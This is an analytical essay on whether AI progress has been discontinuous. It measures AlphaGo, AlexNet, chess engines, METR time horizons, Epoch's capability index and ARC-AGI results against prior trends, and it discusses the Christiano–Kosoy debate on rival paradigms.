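The program that first beat a professional was only two or three years ahead of the trend. Only AlphaGo Zero passes the ten-year threshold, and only at the slower rate. Its lead also depends on the date of the Crazy Stone version that DeepMind rated. If that version was from 2015, the gain took two years instead of five, and the lead at 200 points a year would be about 14 years.

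AI Impacts completed a case study of chess but not of Go. Its usual method would divide DeepMind's progress into four steps. Against a trend of 200 rating points a year, each step is less than five years ahead. The total gain was large but spread over several steps, as with the jet cars of 1964 and 1965.

### Yudkowsky's charge of a measure found in hindsight

When Christiano gave his first estimate in stones, Yudkowsky objected that the obvious measure was Elo. He worried that somebody had been able to "fiddle their hindsight until they found a hindsightful metric" that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what a graph of chess programs would look like if it measured handicaps in pawns. He also doubted that programs had been as strong as 5 dan, and thought going from there to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap.

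Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph was not made with hindsight because it dated from 2014. It was actually from 2013. Both men had some connection to it, since Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and Grace thanked Christiano in her acknowledgements.

The reply succeeds for the series and for the rate of one stone a year, because Grace could not have adjusted either to suit AlphaGo. She had measured Go in ranks because people already rated programs that way. Her report also supports Yudkowsky's general worry. She noted that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another, so it matters that she chose her measure before AlphaGo.

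Christiano also used some later information. He said the trend had continued until 2015, but the report could not have included the last two years of that trend. He took the conversion of 230 points per stone from DeepMind's 2016 paper, though he said he did not entirely believe that figure.

The choice of units affects the forecast as well as the size of the lead. By computer-go.info's rule, a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, the lowest professional grade is slightly above amateur 6 dan, and the highest equals amateur 9 dan. Someone who took the programs' 2012 level as 4 to 5 dan and added a stone a year would have expected them to reach the lowest professional grade in about 2014 and the highest in 2016 or 2017. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. But in Elo points, AlphaGo Lee was nine years of progress above the 2012 level, so someone using that trend would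 not have expected a program that strong until 2021.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues reported an opinion from before AlphaGo that a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. The forecast in ranks did better than that, but Grace did not publish such a forecast, and anyone who makes one now already knows which units give the right answer.

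The reply does not cover the end point, which Christiano openly chose with hindsight, saying that it was better to measure progress "after the dust settles". This choice hurt his own case, because stopping at AlphaGo Fan would have made the lead look much smaller, so he can't fairly be accused of choosing it to make Go look smooth. Still, a critic could pick a version from the table to support almost any view of how abrupt AlphaGo was. A rule written down in 2013 to measure the first program to beat one of the world's best players could have prevented this. Under that rule, the program measured would have been AlphaGo Lee, which was about four or five years ahead.

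### Tree search and neural networks as predecessors

Christiano compared DeepMind's programs with the tree-search programs that held the record in 2012. The tree-search programs choose a move by exploring possible continuations and running many rollouts, in which they play a continuation out to the end of the game with quick, partly random moves.

Tree-search programs may already have been improving more slowly. With a four-stone handicap, Zen beat a top-grade professional in 2012 and Crazy Stone beat another in 2013. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match on even terms to a 6-dan amateur but won one game. Together with Zen's 5 dan in 2011, these results suggest a gain of about one rank in three years. If those years alone set the trend, AlphaGo Zero's 14 stones would equal about 42 years of progress, and its lead would be nearly 40 years. But four results on different hardware are a poor basis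 for a trend, and Zen's KGS ratings rose faster over part of the same period.

Neural networks are the other possible predecessor. A neural network learns to recognise good moves from examples, without having to search ahead. The early ones were weak. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that a program from 1996 reached about 13 kyu on the full-sized board, and that a network from 2008 predicted 34.6% of expert players' moves but could not play at any reasonable level. An observer in 2013 would have had little reason to follow these programs, which still trailed tree search badly after almost twenty years.

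This changed in December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks that consistently beat GNU Go, an older program, and won some games against Fuego, a strong tree-search program. Maddison and his three colleagues, two of them at DeepMind, trained a stronger twelve-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games. Without searching, it won 47% of games against Pachi, another tree-search program, when Pachi used 10,000 rollouts a move, but only 11% when Pachi used 100,000.

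Two other results in the paper suggested that Go programs could soon improve much further. A small three-layer network won only 3.4% of its games against GNU Go. By the Elo formula, the twelve-layer network was about 1,200 points stronger, a gap as large as AlphaGo Fan's later lead over Crazy Stone, and most of that gain came from making the network larger and deeper. The researchers also combined the twelve-layer network with tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. This gain of about 330 points was nearly enough to close the gap of about 360 with Pachi at its stronger setting.

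Anyone who read this paper would have found AlphaGo less surprising than someone who followed only the record holders. AlphaGo used the same combination of networks and search, and all four of the paper's researchers later worked on it. Facebook was also developing a neural-network Go program, DarkForest. But there are too few comparable results for neural-network programs before 2014 to establish a rate of progress, so AlphaGo's jump over them can't be expressed in years of earlier progress. Measured against these programs, much of the abrupt improvement came in 2014, when the networks suddenly became good.

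AlphaGo used both tree search and neural networks, so earlier programs of either kind can reasonably be treated as its predecessors. In 2013, however, only the tree-search programs were an obvious basis for the trend.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

Maddison and his colleagues tried large networks on Go partly because such networks had recently done so well at recognising images. The breakthrough came in 2012 in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AlexNet, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton's team, mislabelled 16.4%. (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives 15.3%.)

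AI Impacts found that AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in percentage points of error removed, 4 years if it is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years if it is measured by the reciprocal. The group thought the last two measures more plausible, because going from 50% error to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. None of these is a ten-year jump, but the trend is based on only two earlier contests, which are too few to establish its shape.

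AlexNet can also be compared with earlier neural networks, such as LeNet of 1998. LeNet's developer, Yann LeCun, wrote in a 2013 email that AlexNet's result had stunned computer vision researchers. But he called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited its success to a very efficient program for graphics chips and a large set of images. LeCun had an interest in stressing the continuity with his own work. LeNet came twelve years before the first ImageNet contest and doesn't appear in its results, so the comparison can't be used to measure AlexNet's advance in years.

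Grace's 2013 report quoted this email. The report therefore included both the Go trend and an account of the method that would soon beat it, but did not connect them.

### Chess ratings

The chess record is longer and smoother than the Go record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used year-end ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest was four years' progress in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead just as the association moved to faster computers. Grace notes that the faster computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the hardware accounts for more than two years of the jump.

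DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, for both chess and Go, so the two games can be compared directly. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 winner of the leading computer championship, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. With each draw counted as half a win, it scored 64%. That is a lead of about 100 rating points, equal to two years of progress in chess. The lead over the trend would be only about one year, compared with roughly ten for AlphaGo Zero in Go. Silver and colleagues warn that frequent draws compress chess ratings, so the true difference between the games is probably smaller.

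Christiano's explanation is that very few people had been trying to build better Go programs. Grace's list supports this, since individuals, pairs or university groups had written nearly all the leading programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. A reader in 2013 could have seen from that list that a large company might make rapid progress if it tried, but not that one was about to try.

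## What the current paradigm is for AI capability

Anyone who claims that a future AI system has jumped ahead will probably compare it with the recent progress of large language models. These are neural networks, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, that learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. But the trend can start in 2019, 2023 or 2024, and it can cover models alone or models combined with other software. Depending on these choices, a model from late 2025 was either almost seven months ahead of the trend or two months behind it.

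### Five candidates

| Candidate | What the series admits | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| All software | Any program that does the task, including hand-written ones | Around 1950 |
| Deep learning | Any many-layered neural network, including AlexNet and AlphaGo | 2012, or 1998 if LeNet counts |
| Pretrained language models | Networks that first learn to predict text | 2018 or 2019, with the first GPT models |
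| Reasoning models | Language models with further training in working through a problem at length | September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Models with tools and surrounding software | A model together with whatever runs it, stores its notes and carries out its commands | No clear date |

No common measure covers all the programs in either of the two broadest candidate paradigms. A chess program would score zero on a coding test, and so would a network that labels photographs. A researcher can track all software on one task, as Grace did for Go, but not on general ability. Language models were the first programs that could attempt almost any written test, which is a practical reason to start the series with them.

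Reasoning models get extra training through reinforcement learning, which has them attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Whether this is a new paradigm depends on the definition. Sood and Tellis separate technologies by scientific principle, so under their rule a reasoning model is a design change within neural networks, as tungsten filaments were within incandescent lighting. Dosi looked instead at which problems engineers work on and what they count as an improvement. There is a fair case for a new paradigm by his standard, because the leading companies moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning at about the time reasoning models appeared.

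### When the trend in time horizons begins

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. It gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, a horizon of 320 minutes.

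Going from 60 minutes to 320 is 2.415 doublings. The lead over the trend is therefore:

lead = 2.415 × (doubling time) − 273 days

METR published three doubling times, for trends with different starting dates.

| METR's trend | Doubling time | Opus 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 202 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 43 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 59 days behind |

The trends' starting dates roughly match two of the candidates for the current paradigm. The trend since 2019 covers pretrained language models from GPT-2 onward, while reasoning models dominate the trend since 2024. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox likewise interprets the chart as a fast trend followed by an even faster one that began with models like o1.

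However, all three rates come from fits that include Opus 4.5, so its own result affects the trend it is being judged against. METR has tested too few older models on its new set of tasks to refit the trend without the later ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes the results from METR's previous set, with release dates. On those tasks, 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. The next table shows a trend of constant percentage growth fitted to the record-setting models up to and including 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

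| Start of trend | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Opus 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 198 days | 195 days |
| 2023 | 7 | 215 days | 234 days |
| 2024 | 5 | 151 days | 84 days |

Opus 4.5 is now ahead of all three trends. It fell behind the trend since 2024 in the first table only because the fast models of 2025 had steepened that trend. In the data to February 2025, the trend since 2023 is also no steeper than the trend since 2019.

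According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, METR's original report of March 2025 gave a doubling time of seven months but noted, based on six data points, that it might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. On the older tasks, Opus 4.5 was 87 days ahead of a five-month doubling trend and 57 days behind a three-month one. An observer in March 2025 therefore had access to both the seven-month trend and the faster one, with little basis for choosing between them.

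None of these leads is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump. At the slowest of METR's rates, Opus 4.5 would have needed a time horizon of about a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, to be ten years ahead of the trend. As with particle accelerators, the trend is so fast that a model could transform the economy without counting as a jump.

Measuring each record separately, as AI Impacts does, makes the steps even smaller. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was 148 days ahead of the trend since 2019. GPT-5 added another 49 days in August, and Opus 4.5 added only 5.

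The measurements are also rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the doubling time since 2023, the model is 76 days behind the trend at the low end and 198 days ahead at the high end. The results also depend on the tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the two GPT-4 versions' horizons fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trends used mostly the same models. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them.

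### A forecast that somebody could check

METR published its three doubling times in January 2026, so they can be treated as predictions made in advance for models released after that. If the time horizon grew at these rates from Opus 4.5 until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it would reach about 14 hours on the trend since 2019, 24 hours on the trend since 2023 and 49 hours on the trend since 2024.

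METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying an account in The Information, reports the main result, that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, the trend since 2024 came closest to the reported horizon.

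This is a better test than any fit to past data, though a loose one. The update used new and much longer tasks, so its hours may not be comparable with January's, and the figure is second-hand. It is still evidence against the longest trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, describes an early 2026 forecast that drew on growth from 2019 to 2025. That growth implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the researcher thought their forecasts were much too conservative.

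A longer record usually gives a more reliable trend, but here it did worse, probably because it averaged two periods with different methods. The successful trend covered only two years, though, and someone who always prefers the latest short trend will sometimes extrapolate from a temporary spurt, as with the land speed record after 1965.

The update also tested work that a computer can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that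 OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. A researcher who tracks research judgement instead of programming might therefore find a slower trend, and a later system that was good at both would look more abrupt against it.

### The Epoch index and the credit for 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. Its index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests on a single scale so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch's related index for mathematics uses this formula:

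chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. On the main index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The lines fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. Two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and this held in about 80% to 90% of trials on resampled data, depending on the penalty. The true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere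 from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it estimates that the acceleration started five months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Epoch's 90% interval for the start of the acceleration runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it also ends before that release.

The likely explanation is that the lines had to meet. Two connected lines can't show a sudden jump, so if reasoning models caused one, the best fit starts the steeper line early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement and compared eight kinds of curve, including separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. The separate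 lines did best on three of the four measures (the main index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index). Reasoning models had a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models.

This supports treating reasoning models as a paradigm with its own curve. Epoch is careful about the cause, because within a few months companies trained more with reinforcement learning, let models write out long reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. Several curves that simply bend upward also predicted well on individual measures. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

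Epoch sorted the models in hindsight, but an observer at the time could have sorted them the same way, since OpenAI presented o1-preview as the start of a new series trained to reason before answering. Nobody could know in September 2024 whether the new series warranted its own trend. On METR's older tasks, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, barely above the 19 minutes of the best earlier model and about a month behind the trend since 2019. Forty days later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, passed it with 30 minutes. The full o1 passed that in December.

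The gain is larger on Epoch's index. The best score before the first reasoning models was 132.3, in May 2024, and o1 reached 142.3 that December. o1 was about 229 days ahead of the trend if the May record is extended at the rate before April 2024, but 28 days ahead at the faster rate afterwards, to which o1 and its successors contributed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after o1 without the same training in reasoning, scored 137.2, so people who followed only conventional models would have seen unremarkable progress.

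### Models that companies have not released

The series can also change depending on whether it includes models that only their makers use. METR spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Measured as a jump, Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, which put it about 11 months ahead of the earlier trend.

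Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7. An explainer by Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer, unreleased models that METR included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks these internal models rule out the reading that there was one step up, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that reading.

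Outsiders could not have drawn the internal curve in advance, and even now they have to take much of it on trust. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later acceleration look larger. On Epoch's index of all companies, though, most of that period falls within the faster trend, so starting the baseline before 2024 would probably make Anthropic's lead even larger.

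### ARC-AGI and the boundary between a model and a system

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In the first version, a player sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on this version. The size of this advance depends almost entirely on which earlier model o3 is compared with.

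Earlier GPT models rose from 0% in 2020, with GPT-3, to about 5% in 2024, with GPT-4o. At that rate of about 1.25 points a year, o3 was some 56 years ahead of a straight-line trend. But over the same period, the best purpose-built programs entered in public contests rose from about 20% to about 55%. Against that trend, o3 was between two and three years ahead.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. A trend that stays close to zero is little help in predicting how fast a model will improve once it can solve any of the puzzles, and a score that can't exceed 100% won't follow a straight line for long. The contest entries ran on a different set of hidden puzzles and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, had strict limits on computing power. Still, anybody in 2024 could have looked up the contest scores, and those made o3 much less surprising than the record of GPT models did.

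The third version of the test raises a different problem, whether to measure the model alone or with the software around it. The player has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions and work out its rules and goal. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations instead of losing part of them.

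| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since a player who keeps forgetting their plans will struggle to learn a game.

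TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The apparent gain was 92 points, but it falls to 55 if both models use the standard harness. The other 37 points came from changing Astra's harness.

A researcher should hold the harness fixed to measure how much the models improved, but use the best system available at each date to measure what a customer could do. The second comparison requires giving the older model a good harness too. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the harness maker Strands Agents, reports that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the maker's own claim, but if it holds up, a weaker model could already do nearly everything that made Astra's score remarkable.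 The missing memory would then have been an entry threshold, much as limited range kept fast aeroplanes out of the Atlantic record.

The table also shows why the boundary between reasoning models and other language models is hard to test by turning reasoning off. Astra still scores 96.7% in the better harness with reasoning effort set to "none". It retains whatever it learned through reinforcement learning, so it is not a conventional model even at that setting.

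ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them. This should help future comparisons, because researchers can choose a harness before they know which one makes a new model look revolutionary. ARC Prize's expectations also show how easily a predicted limit can turn out to be wrong. Before launching the test, it expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

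### Kosoy's objection to the crowded field

Late in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, raised with Christiano the possibility that the next great advance would come from a method nobody was following. She understood him to think that large jumps were possible in a field where few people worked, but that progress in a crowded field would be smooth because people would quickly find the easy improvements. She objected that this prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count.

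The same could happen in AI if a small group discovered some "Technology X" that suddenly overtook everything else. A defender of Christiano's view could say afterwards that AI was crowded but the field of Technology X was not. If the field can be chosen afterwards, no event could count against the view. Kosoy's complaint resembles Yudkowsky's about the graph of Go programs, except that Kosoy objects to the choice of field rather than the choice of measure.

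Christiano answered that he would define the field by what people want done. He would be surprised if an obscure method rapidly overtook the best existing one on a task people care about a lot, even a task as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounted for a small part of progress. He reasoned that if a goal is valuable, many people will pursue it by many routes, including unusual ones.

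This largely answers the objection, since people can name a task before anyone knows which method will win. Magee's functions have the same advantage over his domains. But Christiano's forecast still depends on which tasks count as important and how much attention counts as a lot.

Another participant raised a related point about start-ups, which Kosoy had used as an example of small groups beating large ones. The successful ones look like jumps, but they have to be averaged with the many that failed. If start-ups as a whole earn only slightly more than other investments, their few great successes are what one would expect from taking risks. Kosoy replied that this did not rule out a small group causing a break in AI progress, because a forecast that is smooth on average is compatible with an actual path that is not smooth.

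### Whether a rival is visible before it crosses

Kosoy then distinguished new ideas from gradual improvements. She expected the first version of a new idea to be only slightly better than the existing technology, because turning an idea into a working product takes so much work. Progress would therefore change pace without a sudden jump, but extrapolating the old trend beyond that change would be unreliable.

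Christiano thought that a new idea usually starts out worse than the existing technology. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people notice its promise and invest heavily well before then. Both technologies then improve along continuous curves, and an observer can estimate when the new one will overtake the old. His examples included solar power, digital computers and early cars. He also applied the argument to deep learning, which he then considered useless for nearly all tasks but expected to outperform people and other software at many important ones fairly soon.

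Sood and Tellis's sample of lamps, printers and other products only partly supports his claim, because 12 of the 29 new technologies started ahead of the leading one. Those 12 may have trailed it for years in the laboratory, where buyers couldn't see them.

Reasoning models are a more recent test, and they give some support to both sides. The first one the public saw, o1-preview, already held the record on METR's older tasks, so there were no years in which public reasoning models trailed conventional ones. But it led by only a few minutes and was behind trend when it appeared, so nobody needed to forecast a great leap. The main change afterwards was a steeper trend, as Kosoy expected.

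Christiano acknowledged that a private project might work in secret for years before announcing anything, so that outsiders would see a sudden jump where insiders had seen gradual progress. He thought this was becoming rarer. The dispute over Anthropic's internal models suggests that secrecy still matters, although a lag of months between internal and public models would hide much less than the wartime secrecy that kept the V-2 off civilian charts.

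He also said that AI might well look fairly different within twenty years but probably not within five. The five years are now almost over. If the paradigm is pretrained language models, he was right, because the leading systems are still language models, but if reasoning models count as a new paradigm, one arrived in less than three years. Neither person in the exchange had written down which definition would decide whether he was right.

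In the same series of discussions, Rob Bensinger had considered the possibility that some niche method might reach human-level general intelligence and show that GPT-3 and its mainstream successors had been on a different path. He argued that competition among many capable people to improve AI did not make this absurd, because even an efficient market can miss a fact that no one has discovered. He would accept a very low probability for this possibility from someone who understood intelligence in detail and could show that the existing path led to human-level general intelligence. Even then, he would think it more likely than that person did that somebody would find a shorter path.

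Bensinger gave 2026 as an example of when the niche method might appear. No such method has displaced language models so far, but one year is weak evidence about a possibility he didn't claim was likely. His argument also limits what Christiano's can establish. A crowded field makes it more likely that someone is trying the right method, but doesn't guarantee they will start early enough to leave a long record.

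### What might replace language models

LeCun, whose LeNet was an ancestor of AlexNet, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks text gives a machine too little understanding of the physical world. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting a simplified description of what will happen next, and then to use those predictions for planning. Such a system would replace language models, but it would still be a neural network with many layers and so would continue the deep learning trend. A researcher who treated deep learning as the predecessor might therefore find no change of paradigm.

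Others expect current methods to go much further. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and to become vastly more capable as a result. According to Infobae, METR found no sign at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next twelve months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion. Shah took a broadly similar position in the earlier discussion, where he saw no reason to think the human brain was fundamentally different from a neural network.

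The two camps disagree less about the trend than they seem to. A self-improvement loop needs language models good enough to do AI research, but that research could lead to a different kind of system. So LeCun could be right that language models are not the final method, and the AI Futures Project could still be right about the dates. They disagree directly on whether language models can do research that needs judgement and new ideas. In METR's November results, AI improved rapidly on checkable tasks but designed no useful evaluations, which is consistent with either view.

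### What would count as a visible rival now

A method would count as a rival curve only if it learned or solved problems in a different way and had been selected by a rule written down before it succeeded. An ordinary language model trained by a new company would not qualify. A better harness would not qualify either, unless the series had tracked whole systems from the start.

It would then need several dated results on a task that language models also attempt, with the computing power reported. Three would satisfy AI Impacts' usual rule for accepting a new trend. A single demonstration would show how well it performs but not how fast it is improving. The warning can be short, as the 2014 Go networks became good only ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

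How long the warning lasts depends on how fast the new method improves. Suppose language models have a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, and the new method has a horizon of one minute. The new method is then about 11.2 doublings behind.

| Rival's doubling time | Time until the crossing |
|---|---|
| 2 months | about 4 years and 2 months |
| 1.7 months | about 3 years |
| 1 month | about 1 year and 4 months |

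Another participant in the exchange with Kosoy expected at least three years' warning before a new technology reached transformative AI. By this calculation, a rival that starts at one minute would give that much warning only if it doubled no faster than about every 1.7 months and an observer noticed it at one minute, when it would look like a toy.

The main indices could easily miss progress in a network that learns from video. Epoch AI's index normally requires a model to have scores on at least four of its tests, nearly all of them designed for language models. METR's tasks require a system to follow written instructions and operate a computer. The network might improve for years without being able to do either. If someone then joined it to a language model, the combined system could score far above earlier models on both measures the first time it was tested. An observer who wants to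 anticipate that jump should record the network's progress now on tasks it can already do, such as predicting what happens in a video or controlling a robot, and compare it with the best language models on those tasks.

ARC Prize's contest entries are another series to watch, because they are purpose-built programs that run under tight limits on computing power and ARC Prize lists them separately from the large companies' models. If they started to gain on those models while using far less computation, their scores would form a rival curve in Christiano's sense, and would already be public. But outsiders would learn of a secret project inside a large company only when the company released a product or gave someone like METR access.
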